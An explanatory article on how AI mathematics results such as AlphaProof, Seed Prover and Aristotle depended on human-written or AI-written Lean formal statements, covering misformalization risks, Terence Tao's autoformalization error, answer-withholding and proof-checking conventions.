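# Who wrote the formal statements behind AI results in olympiad and research mathematics

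## What a proof checker verifies, and what it leaves to the reader of the statement

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Lean is both a proof assistant and a programming language in which people and AI systems state theorems and write proofs. Most Lean mathematics builds on Mathlib, a shared library that held 283,067 theorems and 134,678 definitions in July 2026, according to the university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*.

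Several well-known AI results in mathematics are Lean proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in Lean, and ByteDance's Seed Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle did the same with problems from the 2025 IMO. Also in 2025, Math Inc's Gauss produced a Lean proof of the strong prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes lie below a given number. Lean checks the reasoning in such proofs, so readers don't have to trust the AI system. But a person still has to check that the theorem in the Lean file is the one the mathematicians intended.

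### Statement and proof

Here is a very short Lean theorem, which appears in a programming lesson from Third Bit:

```lean
theorem addComm (a b : Nat) :
    a + b = b + a := by
  omega
```

The Lean theorem `addComm` states that a + b = b + a for all natural numbers a and b. The formal statement is everything before the sign `:=`, and the proof is everything after it. The proof here is `by omega`, which calls an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic.

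A small program called the kernel checks each proof, whether a person or a machine found it. The kernel does nothing else, according to the Lean Language Reference, Lean's official manual, so a bug in a proof-finding tool does not make the kernel accept a false theorem. The kernel can have bugs of its own. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records that the developers fixed one in July 2026 that would have let a malicious program "prove" anything. Users can also print the list of axioms behind a theorem. Three axioms are standard, and any other entry means that the author has assumed something extra or left a gap, which Lean users mark with the keyword `sorry`.

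A proof checker establishes that the proof proves the statement, given the definitions and axioms in use, but not that the statement is the right one. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats "does the theorem have a valid proof" and "what does the theorem statement mean" as separate questions, and Lean checks only the first.

A theorem's name is not a reliable guide to what it states, since the author can choose any name. The lecture on autoformalization has a theorem called `primes_are_odd`, which should state that every prime greater than 2 is odd. It actually states that if p is prime and p equals 4, then p is odd. No prime equals 4, so the statement is vacuously true, and Lean accepts it.

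A misformalization is a formal statement that Lean accepts but that does not mean what its author intended. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper on Google DeepMind's collection of open problems stated in Lean, sorts these errors by where they arise. A missing bracket can change how Lean parses a formula. The writer can pick the wrong quantifier or omit a hypothesis. Sometimes the error comes from the mathematical literature, where a typo has spread from paper to paper or the original text was wrong.

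Another group of errors comes from Lean's conventions about numbers. Ordinary mathematics leaves 1/0 undefined, but Lean gives every such expression a value, and 1/0 is 0. In the natural numbers, 2 − 3 is also 0, and division rounds down. Lean users call these "junk values". They are harmless as long as the person writing the statement remembers them.

### Tao's cautionary example

In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao failed to catch an AI tool's mistake in autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language by an AI system. Tao (2026) described the episode in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, posted on the Lean Zulip, the Lean community's public chat forum.

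Tao was working with volunteers on a project about the prime number theorem. One part of it concerned the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to n, and aimed to show that for large n this number is not "highly abundant", meaning that some smaller number has divisors with at least as large a sum. The volunteers worked from a blueprint, a detailed plan of the proof in ordinary mathematical language, cut into small lemmas that they formalized one by one. One lemma involved three primes p₁, p₂, p₃ a little above √n and three primes q₁, q₂, q₃ a little below n. In the blueprint, Prime Number Theorem And's *Tertiary explicit estimates*, it reads:

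```text
1 − 4·p₁p₂p₃ / (q₁q₂q₃)  ≥  1 − 4·(1 + 1/log³√n)^12 / n^(3/2)
```

The exponent 3/2 comes from the sizes of the primes. Three primes near √n multiply to about n^(3/2), three primes near n multiply to about n³, and the ratio is about 1/n^(3/2). The bracket raised to the twelfth power is a small correction.

Tao had GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, translate the lemma into Lean. According to the timestamps in his thread *Explicit estimates, outstanding tasks v2* (2026), he had posted the lemma as an open task by 22:08 on 9 January. Alex Kontorovich, another mathematician on the project, claimed it at 22:19 and announced at 22:38 that AlphaProof had solved it. Tao approved the proof at 23:01. In between, the participants discussed how to label AI-generated proofs and whether to shorten them, but nobody brought up the statement.

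The statement was wrong because in several places it used division of natural numbers where Tao wanted division of real numbers. Natural-number division rounds 3/2 down to 1, so n^(3/2) became n. The lemma covers n from 89,693² (about eight billion) upwards, where this error made the denominator at least 89,693 times too small. The smaller denominator meant subtracting a larger term on the right-hand side, which made the inequality weaker and easier to prove.

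Tao took the blame for missing the error, saying he had not reviewed Copilot's output carefully enough. The translation had passed Lean's type check, and it "looked" right. He also suggested that a person who formalizes a lemma by hand may notice that it is suspiciously easy or oddly stated and go back to the source, while an AI prover may just return the proof. By the next evening, the error had been identified and a correction proposed. Tao accepted the repaired statement, which meant discarding AlphaProof's proof, and opened a new task for the lemma as intended.

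Tao called the error a minor speed bump, reasoning that it would have come to light anyway when somebody tried to use the lemma. The blueprint's figures support this. The final comparison in the argument has a margin of about 0.36/n. The correct lemma uses less than 0.00005/n of that, but the misformalized one would have used about 4/n, more than ten times the margin, so the next volunteer would have seen that the argument failed.

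The same project had plenty of other errors. Copilot also formalized a formula that had been commented out in the blueprint's source file. Steven Rossi noticed that the Lean statement differed from the blueprint, and Rossi, Lin and Tao (2026), in *mobius lemma 2*, traced the extra term to that formula. Aristotle, while working on another lemma, refuted it with a counterexample at n = 9. Errors that make a lemma false tend to be discovered this way, because every attempt at a proof fails, so the errors to worry about are those that make a lemma true but too easy to prove.

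### When nothing comes after the theorem

Tao's reassurance depended on the final theorems being stated correctly. A lemma's statement is tested when a later step uses it, but no later step uses the final theorem, so the whole project can finish without an error message even if that theorem's statement is too weak. The same risk applies to an olympiad problem because the problem is itself the final theorem.

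Writing out a known human solution in Lean can partly substitute for the missing test. Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems for the 2024 IMO, recommends this as a check on the statement. In *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, he considers the risk of mistakes high without it and gives the example of a 2001 IMO problem in miniF2F, a widely used test set for AI provers. The formal version wrongly used a form of subtraction that gives zero when the result should be negative. This check requires a human solution, which a newly solved research problem may not have.

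The risk of misformalization also depends on the subject matter. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested language models on conjectures about integer sequences that an AI agent had put into Lean. It considers the risk relatively low there because such conjectures mostly need only whole numbers and elementary operations. A statement about more elaborate objects depends on a long chain of definitions, and a reader has to trust or check each one.

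Developers can also warn the translating system. The instructions in *AIProver* (2026), a system that formalizes research mathematics, tell the model to choose the number type at the outset and warn that a statement in the wrong type is unfaithful even if it passes Lean's type check. Tao made almost exactly this error. Such an instruction makes the error less likely to recur, but someone still has to check the statement.

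### Answer withheld and answer given

Many olympiad problems ask contestants to find an answer as well as prove it correct. Myers illustrates this with a made-up problem that asks for all natural numbers n for which there are positive whole numbers a, b and c with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The answer is 1 and 2, by Fermat's Last Theorem.

This problem can be stated in Lean with or without its answer. With the answer, the statement is that the set of such n equals {1, 2}, and the prover only has to prove it. Without the answer, the statement is that the set equals `answer`, a blank that the prover must fill before proving anything. Lean users call the first "easy mode" and the second "hard" or "standard" mode. Myers argues for withholding the answer wherever human contestants had to find it. The choice matters more for problems where finding the answer is most of the difficulty than for those where the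 answer is easy to guess from small cases and the proof is the hard part.

When a formal statement leaves the answer blank for the prover to fill in, Lean accepts both a real answer and one that only restates the question, because it cannot distinguish them. In Myers's example, a prover could fill the blank with "the set of all n for which there are positive a, b and c with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ". The theorem then states that this set equals itself, and the proof is a single word, `rfl`, short for reflexivity. If the prover fills in {1, 2} instead, the proof has to contain Fermat's Last Theorem.

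No one has a general automatic test for whether an answer is mathematically meaningful. The notes to the *Formal Conjectures* repository place that question outside the project's scope. The proof-checking service from Axiom Math, an AI company, doesn't check the form of the answer. Its *verify_proof* documentation explains that nobody has defined exactly what counts as a "closed-form solution". A reviewer can judge an answer like {1, 2} at a glance, but when the true answer is itself a complicated expression, the reviewer has to decide whether it solves the problem or only rewords it.

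### Proposed standards for unsolved problems

By the end of 2025, amateurs and professional mathematicians were using AI to turn their arguments into Lean, and AI systems were proving new theorems. On 28 December, Rute (2025) wrote on the Lean Zulip, in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, that the community was not ready for this because it had not agreed on what someone must show when offering Lean code as proof of an important result.

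Rute wanted better guidance, and other participants pointed to the Lean community's page *Did you prove it?*. It lists checks for whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the standard axioms, and whether it proves what its author claims. For the last check, Mathlib contains statements of a few famous results, including Fermat's Last Theorem, that its maintainers have checked. For a theorem not stated in Mathlib, a Lean expert has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. Boris Alexeev had posted proofs without knowing that they used `native_decide`, a shortcut that relies on an axiom beyond the standard three. He thought the page should name misformalization as the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

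Rute also proposed "challenge files", in which a trusted person writes the theorem in Lean and leaves the proof blank. Everyone who claims a proof must prove exactly that statement. A program can then compare the solver's file with the challenge file. The program under discussion was *Comparator*, from the organisation that develops Lean. It checks that the theorem and every definition its statement depends on are the same in both files, which catches a solver who quietly weakens the theorem or redefines addition. It also checks the axioms and runs the proof through the kernel again.

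When Rute wrote, the tool was at best in beta, and it was unclear whether anyone used it. A year later, Lean's manual calls it the gold standard and recommends it for any proof that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

Timothy Chow doubted that the approach would work for every result. Many people can scrutinise a single challenge file for a famous conjecture, but a lemma in a preprint has no such file, and an ordinary referee will struggle to tell whether the Lean version matches the text. Chow suggested setting that harder problem aside for the time being. Myers raised the more practical obstacle that many open problems need definitions Mathlib lacks. The *Formal Conjectures* repository contained more than 4,000 lines of its own definitions.

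Comparator also does not check whether the challenge file states the intended problem. If the file contains Tao's n^(3/2), the tool will accept a valid proof of the wrong inequality. Answers filled into blanks need a further check, which the documentation calls "potentially human". In February 2026 Tao warned that subtle errors in a formal statement can let a claim pass on a technicality, and that the risk is greater when an AI system also wrote the statement.

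So "Lean verified it" leaves four things to find out about any AI result:

1. Who wrote the formal statement? It may have been the developer's staff, an outside expert, or an AI system, possibly the one that went on to prove it.
2. Who supplied the answer, if the problem asked for one? A system that received the answer did less than the contestants had to do.
3. Who checked the statement against the original, and did they have a stake in the result? Tao's lemma had a reviewer, who was also the person responsible for the translation.
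4. Did the developer publish the statement, and when? Outsiders cannot check a file they have not seen, and a statement that was public before the attempt cannot have changed to suit the proof.

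## AlphaProof at the 2024 olympiad: statements written by people, answers found by the system

On 25 July 2024, Google DeepMind announced in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had solved four of that year's six IMO problems. No AI system had previously reached the level of a silver medallist. Each solution earned full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42. A gold medal required 29 points, and 58 of the 609 contestants won gold.

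AlphaProof proved Problems 1, 2 and 6 in Lean. Only five contestants solved Problem 6, the hardest of the year. AlphaGeometry 2, which uses its own geometry language instead of Lean, solved Problem 4. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, 3 and 5. Joseph Myers and the mathematician Timothy Gowers, both former IMO gold medallists, marked the solutions.

DeepMind later applied a new system, AlphaProof Nexus, to research mathematics. Aarhus University (2026) reported that the system resolved 9 of 353 open problems stated in a formal language.

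### What DeepMind disclosed

DeepMind said in a single sentence that the problems had first been "manually translated into formal mathematical language". It did not name the translators. It thanked nine people who "advised and contributed as Lean experts", but did not say who wrote each statement or whether a second person checked it.

Google DeepMind published the three Lean proofs, with their statements, on the day of the announcement, but not the statements of Problems 3 and 5. Eric Wieser (2024), a member of the AlphaProof team, wrote that September in the Lean Zulip thread *IMO results from Google DeepMind* that the two statements existed. He saw little point in publishing them because Myers and David Renshaw had written their own versions.

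This left outsiders unable to tell whether AlphaProof failed on those two problems because they were hard or because their statements were flawed. Problem 5 is about a game on a board with 2,022 hidden monsters, and Myers thought it would be easy to misstate. But an error that made a problem unprovable would only have lowered DeepMind's score.

The solved problems matter more, and independent Lean versions of them existed for comparison. Myers had written Lean statements of all the shortlisted non-geometry problems before the contest. By early August he had submitted human-written Lean solutions of Problems 1, 2 and 6 to Mathlib, without reference to DeepMind's solutions, as far as Wieser knew. Nobody in the Zulip threads about the result reported an error in DeepMind's statements of these three problems.

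### Translation for training and translation for the contest

DeepMind used AI to translate AlphaProof's training problems. Thomas Hubert, one of AlphaProof's lead developers, told reporters that the team had fine-tuned Google's Gemini model to translate a million problem statements from English into Lean, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024). AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove the translated statements, and the team trained it further on the proofs that Lean accepted.

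Readers found this confusing. One participant in Wieser's thread took it to mean that autoformalization of competition problems was more or less solved. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, doubted that and assumed the training problems were synthetic. Wieser replied that they were autoformalized from problems in ordinary language. The reply did not settle how good the translations were, and they did not have to be very good for training.

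According to Jason Rute's summary of a talk by David Silver of DeepMind, the team translated each problem in many ways and was happy with both true and false statements. If the translator turns "every prime greater than 2 is odd" into "every prime is odd", the new statement is false, since 2 is prime, but AlphaProof can still practise reasoning about primes by disproving it, and Lean can check the disproof. Tao's misformalized lemma would also have been a usable exercise. Such errors are mainly a problem when they make a statement trivial, which wastes computing.

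A contest problem is different because the points are for solving that particular problem. If the formal statement is easier than the original, as Tao's was, proving it doesn't solve the problem. People can also write and check six statements by hand, which is impossible with a million.

During the contest, AlphaProof generated its own variations of the problems and kept training on them until it found a full solution. Errors in these variations would have been as harmless as errors in the earlier training problems, because AlphaProof still had to prove the statement that people had written.

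### Problem 1, from blank to answer

Problem 1 is to find all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + ... + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n. The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

The answer is the even integers. If α = 2m, nothing needs rounding and the sum is 2m(1 + 2 + ... + n) = m·n(n + 1), a multiple of n. No other number works. Subtracting an even integer from α changes the sum by a multiple of n, so it is enough to check values of α above −1 and up to 1. For α = 1, the sum at n = 2 is 3, which is not a multiple of 2. For α between 0 and 1, at the first n for which nα is at least 1, all the earlier terms are 0 and the last is 1, so the sum is 1, which is not a multiple of n. A similar argument excludes negative values, leaving only 0.

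Floris van Doorn, a mathematician, asked Wieser whether AlphaProof had received a statement equivalent to this one:

```lean
theorem imo_2024_p1 :
    {α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, n > 0 →
      (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ k ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊k * α⌋}
    = _ := by
  sorry
```

Wieser confirmed it. The part in braces is the set of real numbers α that satisfy the condition, and the vertical stroke before the sum means "divides". The annotation `(n : ℤ)` treats n as an integer rather than a natural number, because the sum can be negative. The underscore is the blank for the answer. Myers's *International Mathematical Olympiad 2024, Problem 1*, an entry in a public catalogue of Lean problems, states the same condition and also leaves the answer blank.

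The AlphaProof team added a safeguard so that nothing put in the blank could change what kind of equation the statement was. Wieser explained why in a thread that AaronHu (2024) started under the title *The set of all even numbers*. Without it, a program that pasted text into the blank could paste `Int`, Lean's name for the type of integers. The equation would then compare two types instead of two sets of real numbers, and nobody could prove or disprove it.

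The safeguard would not stop a prover from restating the problem as its own answer. Mario Carneiro, a Lean expert, asked what prevented this, and Wieser asked in return what prevents a human contestant from doing it. Markers prevent contestants from doing so. Myers called Problem 1 a good example of a problem that is hard to mark automatically, because its answer can reasonably be written in several ways. The published answer, `{α : ℝ | ∃ k : ℤ, Even k ∧ α = k}`, is plainly the set of even integers.

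DeepMind wrote that AlphaProof solved its problems "by determining the answer and proving it was correct". The published theorem includes the answer, however, so a reader could easily think that people had supplied it. Heather Macbeth, a mathematician, asked about this within half an hour of the announcement, and AaronHu asked again in August. Buzzard confirmed that the answers had been withheld from the system, and said that otherwise he "would have been ripping the claim to shreds".

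Problem 6 shows why he would have objected. The task is to find the smallest number c such that, for every function in a certain class, a particular expression takes at most c different values. The answer is 2, so a solver has to find a function in the class for which the expression takes two different values. Supplying the answer would have revealed that such a function exists. It would have helped less in Problem 1, where trying a few numbers suggests the answer, the even integers.

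The answers came from a separate step, which DeepMind described in its *Nature* article of November 2025. Oliver Tacmon quoted the passage in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a thread opened by Wieser (2025). For the four problems that asked for an answer, the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a publicly available language model, generate hundreds of candidates. The model could run Python code, and its prompt included examples written by people. The right answer was among the candidates for all four problems.

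Gowers explained on X in 2024 that many of the guessed answers were equivalent, and that the system ruled out many others by finding simple counterexamples. In Problem 1, for example, the guess "all integers" fails for α = 1 and n = 2. The system then worked on the short list that remained.

One of the four was Problem 5, which AlphaProof never proved. A contestant who finds the right answer without proving it gets at most one point out of seven, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. DeepMind's 28 points included none for Problem 5.

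### The comparison with a silver medallist

Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each. DeepMind reported that its systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. AlphaProof needed more than 60 hours for some problems, according to Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year's Math Olympiad* (2024).

These times probably exclude the translation. DeepMind said so explicitly only for the geometry problem, which AlphaGeometry 2 solved within 19 seconds "after receiving its formalization". For the Lean problems, it wrote that the translation came first and gave the solving times, but did not report how long the translators took. Myers later estimated that a game problem from the 2012 IMO would take an hour or two to state formally, and he did not expect it to be much harder to state than other game problems. If the 2024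 problems were similar, the translators' time would add little to 60 hours, though it would be far longer than 19 seconds.

Buzzard asked on the day of the announcement whether anyone could claim a silver medal after spending three days on one problem. Gowers agreed that contestants with that much time would have scored higher, but he considered the result well beyond what earlier automatic provers could do and expected the times to come down. The proofs were worth 28 points, but that score doesn't show that the systems could have earned it under contest conditions.

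The human translation was a second departure from those conditions. On X, Gowers mentioned it as a qualification, but wrote that "the essential mathematics was done by the program". His claim is easy to accept for Problem 1, where the Lean statement follows the English almost phrase by phrase. Contestants also depend on translators, since they receive the problems in their own languages. But a Lean translator has more to decide, especially in a problem like the monster game, where even the idea of a strategy has to be expressed formally.

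### Definitions written as hypotheses

Myers later objected to the form of DeepMind's statements. Problem 6 calls a function f on the rational numbers "aquaesulian" if, for all x and y, either f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y). In Lean, people usually define such a term first and then use it in the theorem. DeepMind instead put everything into a single theorem, which starts with an unspecified property called `IsAquaesulian` and assumes, as a hypothesis, that a function has this property exactly when it satisfies the condition.

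The two forms are mathematically equivalent here because the hypothesis completely defines the property. In general, though, a translator may write hypotheses that contradict each other, which makes the theorem vacuously true, like the lecture's theorem about a prime equal to 4. A mistaken ordinary definition may describe the wrong thing, but it does not introduce a contradiction.

Myers called the conversion artificial and argued that an AI prover should be able to work with separate definitions, since Lean users write them all the time. He was concerned with how useful AlphaProof would be outside a contest, and did not suggest that the three proofs were invalid.

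DeepMind kept the single-theorem form in *The formal-imo benchmark*, a collection of formal IMO statements that it published alongside the *Nature* article. According to the collection's notes, Google chose this form because it is closest to the style of miniF2F, the older test set. Google wrote some of the statements itself and adapted others from miniF2F and Mathlib. It does not say in the notes whether the 2024 files are the ones AlphaProof received. Unlike the contest statements, the files include the answers, marked `answer()`, so anyone testing a prover under the 2024 conditions has to remove them first.

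Myers (2025), in *formal-imo (discussion)*, pointed out that the entry for Problem 3 of 2012, a guessing game with a liar, was a placeholder with no mathematical content. Wieser replied that the team had decided a correct formalization was not worth the time. He promised to fix any mistakes people found in the collection and invited others to contribute the missing statement, but warned that reviewing it would be a lot of work. Myers's estimate of an hour or two was for this problem and assumed that the writer could use separate definitions.

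## Seed Prover and Aristotle at the 2025 olympiad: two developers, two sets of statements

Six months before the 2025 IMO, Myers (2025) proposed in *Suggested formalization conventions* that every AI system attempting the problems in Lean should receive the same formal statements. If each developer writes its own, a difference in results may come from the statements instead of the provers. Myers also thought a version written independently of the developers would be a better test of any single system.

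Myers's conventions keep the Lean text close to the English paper that contestants receive. Conditions are kept even if no proof needs them, and terms that the problem introduces get separate definitions. The choice of source text also matters. In the version on the official IMO website, Problem 5 of 1971 is to prove that a certain finite set exists, and the empty set meets the conditions. Myers found that the original exam paper includes the word "non-empty".

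Myers suggested that several people catch mistakes by comparing each other's statements with the original word by word, in both directions. He didn't expect the writing to take long once Mathlib had the necessary definitions. DeepMind hadn't finished its statement of the monster game on the day the 2024 problems arrived, and Myers blamed the decision to put everything into one theorem.

Myers himself raised a practical difficulty with a shared version. Lean and Mathlib change constantly, so a prover trained on an old version may have learned lemma names that no longer exist. He still leaned towards a recent version, because a useful prover should be able to cope with the changes.

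On 16 July 2025, after the new problems were released, Myers (2025) published Lean versions of the five non-geometry problems in *IMO 2025 problem statements*. Developers could use these or agree on another version that followed publicly discussed conventions. He wrote that if several developers reported Lean results without a common version, they would have "earned criticism for evading comparability of their results". ByteDance and Harmonic each later used their own versions.

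### How the encoding could change Problem 1

In Problem 1, a line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line x + y = 0. For a given whole number n of at least 3, the points to cover are all (a, b) where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b is at most n + 1. The task is to find every k for which n different lines, exactly k of them sunny, can cover these points.

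The answer is 0, 1 and 3. For n = 3, the vertical lines x = 1, x = 2 and x = 3 cover all six points, and none of these lines is sunny. Three sunny lines also cover the points: one through (1, 1) and (2, 2), one through (1, 2) and (3, 1), and one through (1, 3) and (2, 1). The hard part is proving that no other k is possible for any n.

A translator has to decide how to represent a line. Myers used lines in the Euclidean plane, as Mathlib defines them. Another translator could represent a line by the numbers u, v and w in its equation ux + vy = w. A point lies on the line if its coordinates satisfy the equation, and the line is sunny if u and v are different and neither is 0. Since the points in the problem have integer coordinates, the translator could require u, v and w to be integers too.

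The whole-number version has the same answer, but this has to be proved. A line through two of the points always has an equation with whole-number coefficients, but a line through only one of them may not, so someone has to show that another line can replace it. A translator who chooses this version has done a little of the solver's work. Under Myers's conventions, the prover may convert the problem into any form if it proves the two forms equivalent.

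Ralph Furman wondered in Myers's thread whether a finite or whole-number version would be easier to solve. It may be, because Myers expected that people who solved his version in Lean would have to add material to Mathlib for handling lines using coordinates, and a prover that starts from equations can skip that step. But neither ByteDance nor Harmonic reported running its system on both kinds of statement, so the size of the effect is unknown.

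### Seed Prover: human translators and answers from a language model

ByteDance took part in the 2025 IMO by official invitation. On 23 July, the ByteDance Seed Team announced in *ByteDance Seed Prover Achieves Silver Medal Score at IMO 2025* (2025) that the problems had been "formalized by humans to ensure their accuracy". The IMO certified 30 points, enough for a silver medal, with scores of 2/7/7/7/7/0 on the six problems.

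Seed Prover earned 21 points of that score by proving Problems 3, 4 and 5 in Lean. A separate system, Seed-Geometry, solved Problem 2 in two seconds, after people had written the problem in that system's own geometry language. The remaining 2 points were for Problem 1, where Seed Prover found the right construction during the contest but could not complete the proof.

Seed Prover finished Problem 1 after four more days of searching, with a proof of about 4,000 lines. The IMO did not score this proof, according to the notes in ByteDance Seed's repository of the proofs, *Seed-Prover* (2025). Full marks on Problem 1 would have brought the total to 35, the gold-medal threshold. This has caused some confusion, and Harmonic's technical paper later credited Seed Prover with a gold-medal score.

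The announcement did not explain where the answers came from. This mattered for every Lean result that year because all five non-geometry problems required an answer. AlphaProof had set a precedent by finding its own answers, and Jason Rute predicted in Myers's thread that people would be quick to criticise any system that didn't.

ByteDance's technical paper, *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), reports that human experts translated all the problems and that Seed1.6-Thinking, a ByteDance language model, generated candidate answers "before translation". The order suggests that the experts' statements already included an answer, so Seed Prover was probably given one that came from another AI system.

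The paper leaves out how many candidates the model produced and how the team identified the right answer. AlphaProof tried to disprove the wrong candidates. Seed Prover could have done the same, since it routinely tries to disprove its own conjectures. But if the experts picked the most promising candidate, they helped with the mathematics. ByteDance also did not name the experts or say whether anyone else checked their statements.

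The repository lists Lean files for Problems 1, 3, 4 and 5, compiled under Lean 4.14.0. Myers had promised only that his statements would work in version 4.21.0 and a slightly newer one. To use them, ByteDance would have needed to adapt them or update its prover, but it didn't say why it wrote its own statements.

### Aristotle: who wrote the statement files?

Harmonic, an American company that aims to build "mathematical superintelligence", presented its results in a livestream on 28 July. Alex Meiburg (2025), who had worked on Aristotle, posted links to the video and the Lean files in the Lean Zulip thread *Harmonic*. Harmonic claimed gold-medal-level performance, with solutions to five of the six problems, but did not report a score from the IMO's graders.

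Myers noticed that the video showed a statement file that already contained the answer, apparently as the input to the prover, and he asked whether Aristotle had worked in easy mode. He also asked for the statement of the unsolved Problem 6, and asked why Harmonic had prepared its own statements and whether it had tried to coordinate with other developers.

Tudor Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, replied the next day. He said the answer in the file came from a separate system, and Aristotle's Lean prover received none of the reasoning behind it. He said Harmonic had no more to share about how that system worked.

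This left open who had turned the answer into a Lean statement. The mathematician Emily Riehl asked on 31 July whether the separate system had generated the full statement files or only proposed an answer for people to use when writing them. She also asked how long each stage had taken. The archived thread contains no reply to her.

In *Aristotle*, Harmonic's technical paper published later that year, Achim, Best, Der and colleagues (2025) state that they translated each problem into Lean "by hand", and that this was the only formalization people did. For problems that asked for an answer, a language model with access to mathematical programming tools first generated candidate answers. The arrangement was much like ByteDance's. Like ByteDance's account, the paper does not say how the team settled on one candidate, which people wrote the statements or who checked them.

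AI did translate the many lemmas in Aristotle's proofs. Achim and colleagues say the translation is noisy and typically leaves errors in the lemma statements. Like errors in the variations that AlphaProof generated for itself, these can waste time but can't produce a false solution.

Problem 2, the geometry problem, is harder to classify. Harmonic's paper says the repository holds Lean statements and proofs of Problems 1 to 5, but it also describes a dedicated geometry solver that works outside Lean, and does not explain how the solver's work relates to the Lean proof of Problem 2. Myers classes solutions in special geometry languages as informal when they depend on a diagram for facts such as the orientation of an angle. He put AlphaGeometry's 2024 solution in this category.

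Achim did post the statement of Problem 6, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. His version leaves the answer blank. It introduces the permitted arrangements through a hypothesis, which is the same single-theorem form Myers had criticised in DeepMind's statements.

Myers also asked Harmonic, if it ever solved an open problem with AI, to disclose at the same time every problem the system had tried and failed to solve. Andy Jiang, another participant, found this as strange as asking a mathematician after a talk about all the questions they had failed to solve. Myers answered that leaving out the failures would create publication bias. Achim did not take up the request.

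### What outsiders found in Harmonic's files

Bhavik Mehta, a Lean expert, reported on 30 July that the theorems in Harmonic's statement files did not match those in its solution files. He didn't describe the differences, so they may have been trivial, but someone who checked only the statement files would not have checked the theorems that Aristotle proved. Mehta also found that the repository's standard build command did not check any of the solutions. Martin Dvořák, another participant, had already built everything successfully on his own computer.

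A more technical complaint concerned Problem 4. It asks for all possible first terms of an infinite sequence in which each later term is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the term before it. A proper divisor of a number is any divisor except the number itself. Starting from 6 works, because 3 + 2 + 1 is 6 again. Starting from 12 fails, because the next term is 6 + 4 + 3 = 13, which has only one proper divisor.

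Harmonic's statement picked out the three divisors by their positions in a sorted list, using the operation `[i]!`. If the list is too short, this operation reports an error when it runs and returns a default value, which is 0 for natural numbers. For 13, whose only proper divisor is 1, the sum would be 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, and the sequence could continue. The problem rules this out by requiring every term to have at least three proper divisors, so the statement is correct if it includes that condition. Myers's version took the first three entries of the list and added them up, which cannot cause such an error. His conventions did not warn against `[i]!` because it had never occurred to him that anyone would use it in a problem statement.

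The operation caused trouble when combined with `native_decide`, a command that appeared in Harmonic's proofs of Problems 3 and 4. Lean's ordinary `decide` has the kernel work through a yes-or-no question step by step. `native_decide` compiles the question into a program, runs it and accepts the result using an extra axiom. This is faster and can handle definitions the kernel can't evaluate, but the reader then has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its much smaller kernel.

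Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, checked the uses of `native_decide` by hand and found them correct. Two of them, however, relied on default values and would raise errors if run separately. "True, but ... not reassuring," Morrison wrote. Mehta traced errors of this kind to the `[i]!` in the Problem 4 statement, so the way Harmonic wrote the statement also made the proof harder to trust.

Meiburg later counted one `native_decide` in the proof of Problem 3, four in a first proof of Problem 4 and eleven in a second. Most established very simple facts. The one in Problem 3 checked that the highest power of 2 dividing 8 is 2³, and one in Problem 4 checked that the set {1, 2, 3} has at least three elements. The ordinary `decide` could have proved the fact about the set, but not the one about powers of 2, because of how Mathlib defines the function involved.

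Myers thought that such proofs should not count as formally verified. If a person has to review a proof, and not just its statement, in his view it counts as an informal solution. He accepted `native_decide`, like `sorry`, in work in progress but not in a finished proof. Niels Voss, another participant, would accept the solutions if replacing the command was a negligible edit.

Achim defended `native_decide` as a very powerful tool. He said Harmonic rarely found correctness problems with it, and when it did, quickly reported them to Lean's developers and updated Aristotle to avoid them. He added that Harmonic could switch off `native_decide` with little loss of performance for applications that needed a smaller trusted code base, but saw no need to do so when training AI to reason.

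Myers's objection is strong as a point about labels, because the appeal of a Lean proof is that nobody needs to read it, and Morrison had to read this one. Agreeing with Myers doesn't require doubting Aristotle's mathematics, since 8 is plainly 2³.

### Why there was no common version

Asked about common statements, Achim said there had been no official AI competition, and so no official Lean statements. He thought the IMO committee would be the right group to organise such statements the following year, if it was interested.

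Myers agreed that the event was not a competition between AI systems. He wanted common formal statements for scientific evaluation, and had said so publicly months before. He believed the IMO had been ready to provide them. At the start of the event, the IMO's Chief Coordinator, who oversees the marking, was asking him about Lean versions. A few days later, the organisers concluded that all the AI developers wanted the problems only in English.

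Both accounts can be true. No official Lean statements existed, perhaps because no developer had asked for them. ByteDance and Harmonic could also have tested their systems on Myers's statements as well as their own. He had pointed out in his thread on conventions that running a prover on both versions would show how much the choice of statement mattered.

### Seed Prover 1.5 and the Putnam competition

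In December 2025 ByteDance introduced a successor, Seed Prover 1.5. Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Prover 1.5*, reported that within nine hours it solved 11 of the 12 problems from that year's Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates. The system starts from a Lean statement, but neither the paper nor the company's post about the result, *Seed Prover 1.5* (ByteDance Seed, 2025), says who wrote the Putnam 2025 statements or supplied the answers in them. ByteDance did publish the Lean code, so outsiders can compare the statements with the exam. The team avoided `native_decide` in its Putnam proofs, calling it "unsafe".

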